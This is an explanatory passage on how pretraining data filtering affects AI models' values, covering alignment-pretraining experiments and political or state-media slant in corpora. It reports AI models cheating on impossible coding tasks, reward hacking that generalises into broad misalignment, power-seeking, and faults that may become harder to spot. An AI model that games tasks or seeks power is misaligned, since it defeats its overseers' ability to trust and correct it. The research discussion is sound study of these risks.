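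A test in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supports the second explanation. One copy of a model about the size of o4-mini got 230,000 of the good documents in its training data, another got 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third got neither. All three then went through reasoning training but no safety training. On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copy with good documents still did best and the copy with bad documents did worst, though the differences were smaller than in the original study.

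The advantage of good documents over bad ones mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. In ordinary conversations, the two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding problems that invite cheating, the three showed no consistent difference. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, good or bad, may make the issue more prominent to the model. The experiment didn't remove any text, so it doesn't show whether the effect of filtering would fade in the same way.

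Minder and colleagues included a filtered model in their comparison. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, judging what each page described against a written list of principles. Half of the commented text was harmful and half harmless. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments from the start and another with the comments only in midtraining. The third, the filtered model, had no comments and was not trained to predict the harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens.

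The researchers gave all the models the same chat training, then tested them on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model trained with comments from the start chose the risky action 18 points less often than an ordinary model. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the models without early comments, including the filtered one, ranked learning and creativity highest. The filter removed harmful pages of all kinds rather than pages about AI, so this result doesn't contradict the drop from 45% to 31%. But it suggests that removing harmful text is a poor way to give a model particular values.

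The two studies found different effects from adding material late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding half a billion tokens of good examples at the very end of base training worked nearly as well after post-training as spreading ten times as many throughout. The models made misaligned choices on 15.2% and 13.2% of article questions, respectively. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, comments added late made the model harder to trick into harmful answers but did not change its values.

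How closely each test resembled the training text may explain the difference. Perhaps a model can learn late in training what an AI should do in a familiar scenario but needs longer exposure to apply a principle to an unfamiliar dilemma. This is an inference from two studies that used different text and different tests. The benefit of early comments was also much smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it depended on chat training written in the same voice as the comments.

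### Objections to filtering text about AI

Choosing between two written actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were too weak for more realistic tests. They checked the questions by giving them to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be harmless and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This confirms that a capable model can tell the aligned action from the misaligned one, but not that a model which picks the aligned action would also act that way when cheating was useful and unlikely to be noticed.

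A filter strict enough to remove nearly every description of a bad AI also removes most of what a model could learn about AI. The researchers said in discussions with readers that they did not expect to recommend such filtering, mainly for this reason. A model with a poor understanding of AI risk would be less useful for safety research and could give bad advice to policymakers and the public.

One reader was concerned that the filter removes most writing about whether an AI's actions are good or bad. A model that has never read about reward hacking, which means earning reward by cheating on a task, may try it less often in post-training. But if it does discover a way to cheat and gets rewarded, it has less context for interpreting what happened and may learn a broader lesson than the developer intended.

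Some evidence suggests that how a model interprets an action affects what else it learns from being trained on it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in realistic training. Adding documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated that effect. The cheating led to wider misbehaviour only when the model had learned to regard cheating as something a bad AI does. Filtering out text could therefore break a harmful association or prevent a useful one from forming.

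Another reader worried that teaching a model to expect AI assistants to be good could make its faults harder to find. When a current model learns something bad in post-training, it often starts behaving badly in obvious ways, perhaps because its training text is full of obvious villains. A model with a strong expectation that AI assistants are good might acquire one specific fault and otherwise seem fine, so this warning sign would be lost.

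Some readers doubted that stories are the main danger. In their view, a capable system with almost any goal has reason to seek power, whether or not it has read about power-seeking machines, because power helps it achieve the goal. The researchers agree that this risk is separate, but reply that filtering could help measure it. If a model trained without such stories still seeks power, imitation is a less likely cause. That seems a good use for filtered models, even if developers never release one.

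### Political stance in whole corpora

Descriptions of people also carry values, and political opinions are the easiest to measure. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from four open corpora used before post-training and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. In Olmo 3's main corpus, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right.

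For eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the researchers then measured the balance of the training text as

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. To measure the models' own positions, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries and collected 2,160 answers to each. The correlation between the positions in the text and those of the models was 0.88.

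This correlation doesn't show that the text caused the opinions, and it gives little guidance on filtering. The corpora were very similar to one another on the eight issues, so a model's opinions would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The labels are also uncertain. On a test set of news articles, the classifier gave 14% of neutral articles a left or right label. It gave only about 6% of ordinary web pages either label, so its error rate on those must be lower, but mistakes could still make up a good part of that 6%.

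The similarity of the corpora suggests that routine cleaning leaves the overall political balance mostly intact. Removing a few large political forums might change it more, but Ceron and colleagues did not test source removal.

### Political stance and the choice of sources

An older experiment, by Shangbin Feng and colleagues in 2023, came closer to testing the effect of sources. They trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though usually only slightly. For RoBERTa, Reddit had more influence on social questions and news had more influence on economic ones. The experiment added sources to small models that had already finished pretraining, so it can't show what happens when a source is missing from the start.

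The best recent evidence on whole sources comes from state-controlled news outlets, because researchers can identify them by publisher rather than by what each article argues. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined audits of commercial models with pretraining experiments and concluded that government control of the media already affects what models write. Models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The pretraining experiments matter because this finding is only a correlation.

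A source's influence probably depends on how much other text exists in the same language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles and finds that such outlets supply up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Filtering them out would remove a strong government slant, but also up to that share of the text from which a model could learn the language. An English corpus could lose the same outlets with hardly any effect on the model's fluency.

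The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, considered both publisher and topic when they filtered Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points to a list of state-linked domains that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, which a source-level rule could use. But Russian law suppresses dissent on certain topics, including LGBT rights, so even independent Russian websites tend to carry only the official view of them. Blocking state outlets would not remove that slant, so the developers also filtered some Russian text by topic.

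Conversely, a rule aimed at one topic can remove much more than that topic when it excludes whole publishers. In a case study in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Russian and Ukrainian state media took opposite positions on Crimea. The Russian outlets' English-language coverage spanned a wide range of international affairs, while the Ukrainian outlets concentrated on Ukraine. Dropping the Russian outlets because of Crimea would also remove their reporting on many other countries.

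### What disappears along with a source

Any effect of a source-level threshold on a model's values has to be inferred, but an invented example shows how one could arise. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents about a policy, 600 in favour and 400 against, for a balance of (600 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.2. One forum supplies 200 of them, 20 in favour and 180 against, and a toxicity classifier flags 60 of the forum's opposing posts as abusive.

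Document-level filtering removes the 60 abusive posts, and the balance rises to 0.28. A source-level threshold of 20% removes the entire forum, because 30% of its posts are flagged, and the balance rises to 0.45. This also removes 120 civil arguments against the policy from the training data because other people on the same site wrote abusive posts. A state news agency would easily stay under the same threshold, since official propaganda is usually polite.

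Filtering out a forum also removes the disagreements within it. On a forum that leans heavily one way, the replies may contain the most detailed answers to that side's arguments, written by people who know them well. General news sites report that the two sides disagree, but they seldom follow an argument through repeated objections. A model trained without the forum might be able to state both sides' conclusions but be worse at explaining why people hold them.

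Tone and norms are harder to count. Forum members correct one another, apologise and ask for sources. Encyclopedias and news agencies show little of this, because editors settle disputes before publication or on separate pages. If a threshold removed most forums and kept reference sites, the model would probably sound more neutral, and its training data would probably contain fewer examples of people changing their minds. It is unknown whether that would change the model's behaviour.

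*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* hints that judgements on a text have more effect when the model also learns the text itself. In one small-scale version, the model was trained to predict the first-person comments but not the harmful pages they were attached to, and it followed the written principles little better than an ordinary model did. Another model wrote those comments, so they are only a rough stand-in for forum replies.

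A source-level threshold would be hard to set for writing about AI. With the blocklist from *Alignment Pretraining*, a 10% threshold would remove many ordinary technology sites. A 50% threshold would mainly remove specialist sites, such as AI companies' blogs, machine-learning courches and AI safety forums. Those forums contain many frightening scenarios, but also much of the careful writing about what a well-behaved AI would do instead. Plot summaries of films about killer robots would mostly stay, because they are on general film sites where few pages mention AI. The model could then end up with a more villainous picture of AI than it would have without filtering.
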